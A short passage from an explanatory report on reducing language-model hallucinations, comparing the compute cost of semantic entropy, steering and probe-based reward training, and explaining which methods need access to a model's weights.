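Filters vary more in how much compute they use. Semantic entropy needs ten extra answers per question, while steering adds almost no compute to generating a single answer.

Probes can also make reinforcement learning cheaper. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), probes supply the reward for training a model to retract or correct its false claims. Goodfire, the company behind the work, puts the cost of about 360 updates at roughly $2,500. Hallucinations fell by 58%, but this relied on generating 32 candidate corrections and keeping the best. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model hallucinating less by itself.

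Steering and probes require access to a model's activations, so only its developer or someone with the weights can use them. Reward training changes the weights, but customers can use it without having them if the developer runs the training with a grader the customer defines. OpenAI began offering this for o4-mini in 2025. Without such a service, customers of a closed model can still write prompts, ask for a stated confidence, or sample several answers and compare them. A developer could let customers set a confidence threshold or α, but customers would need to test each value of α on their own questions to learn its effect.
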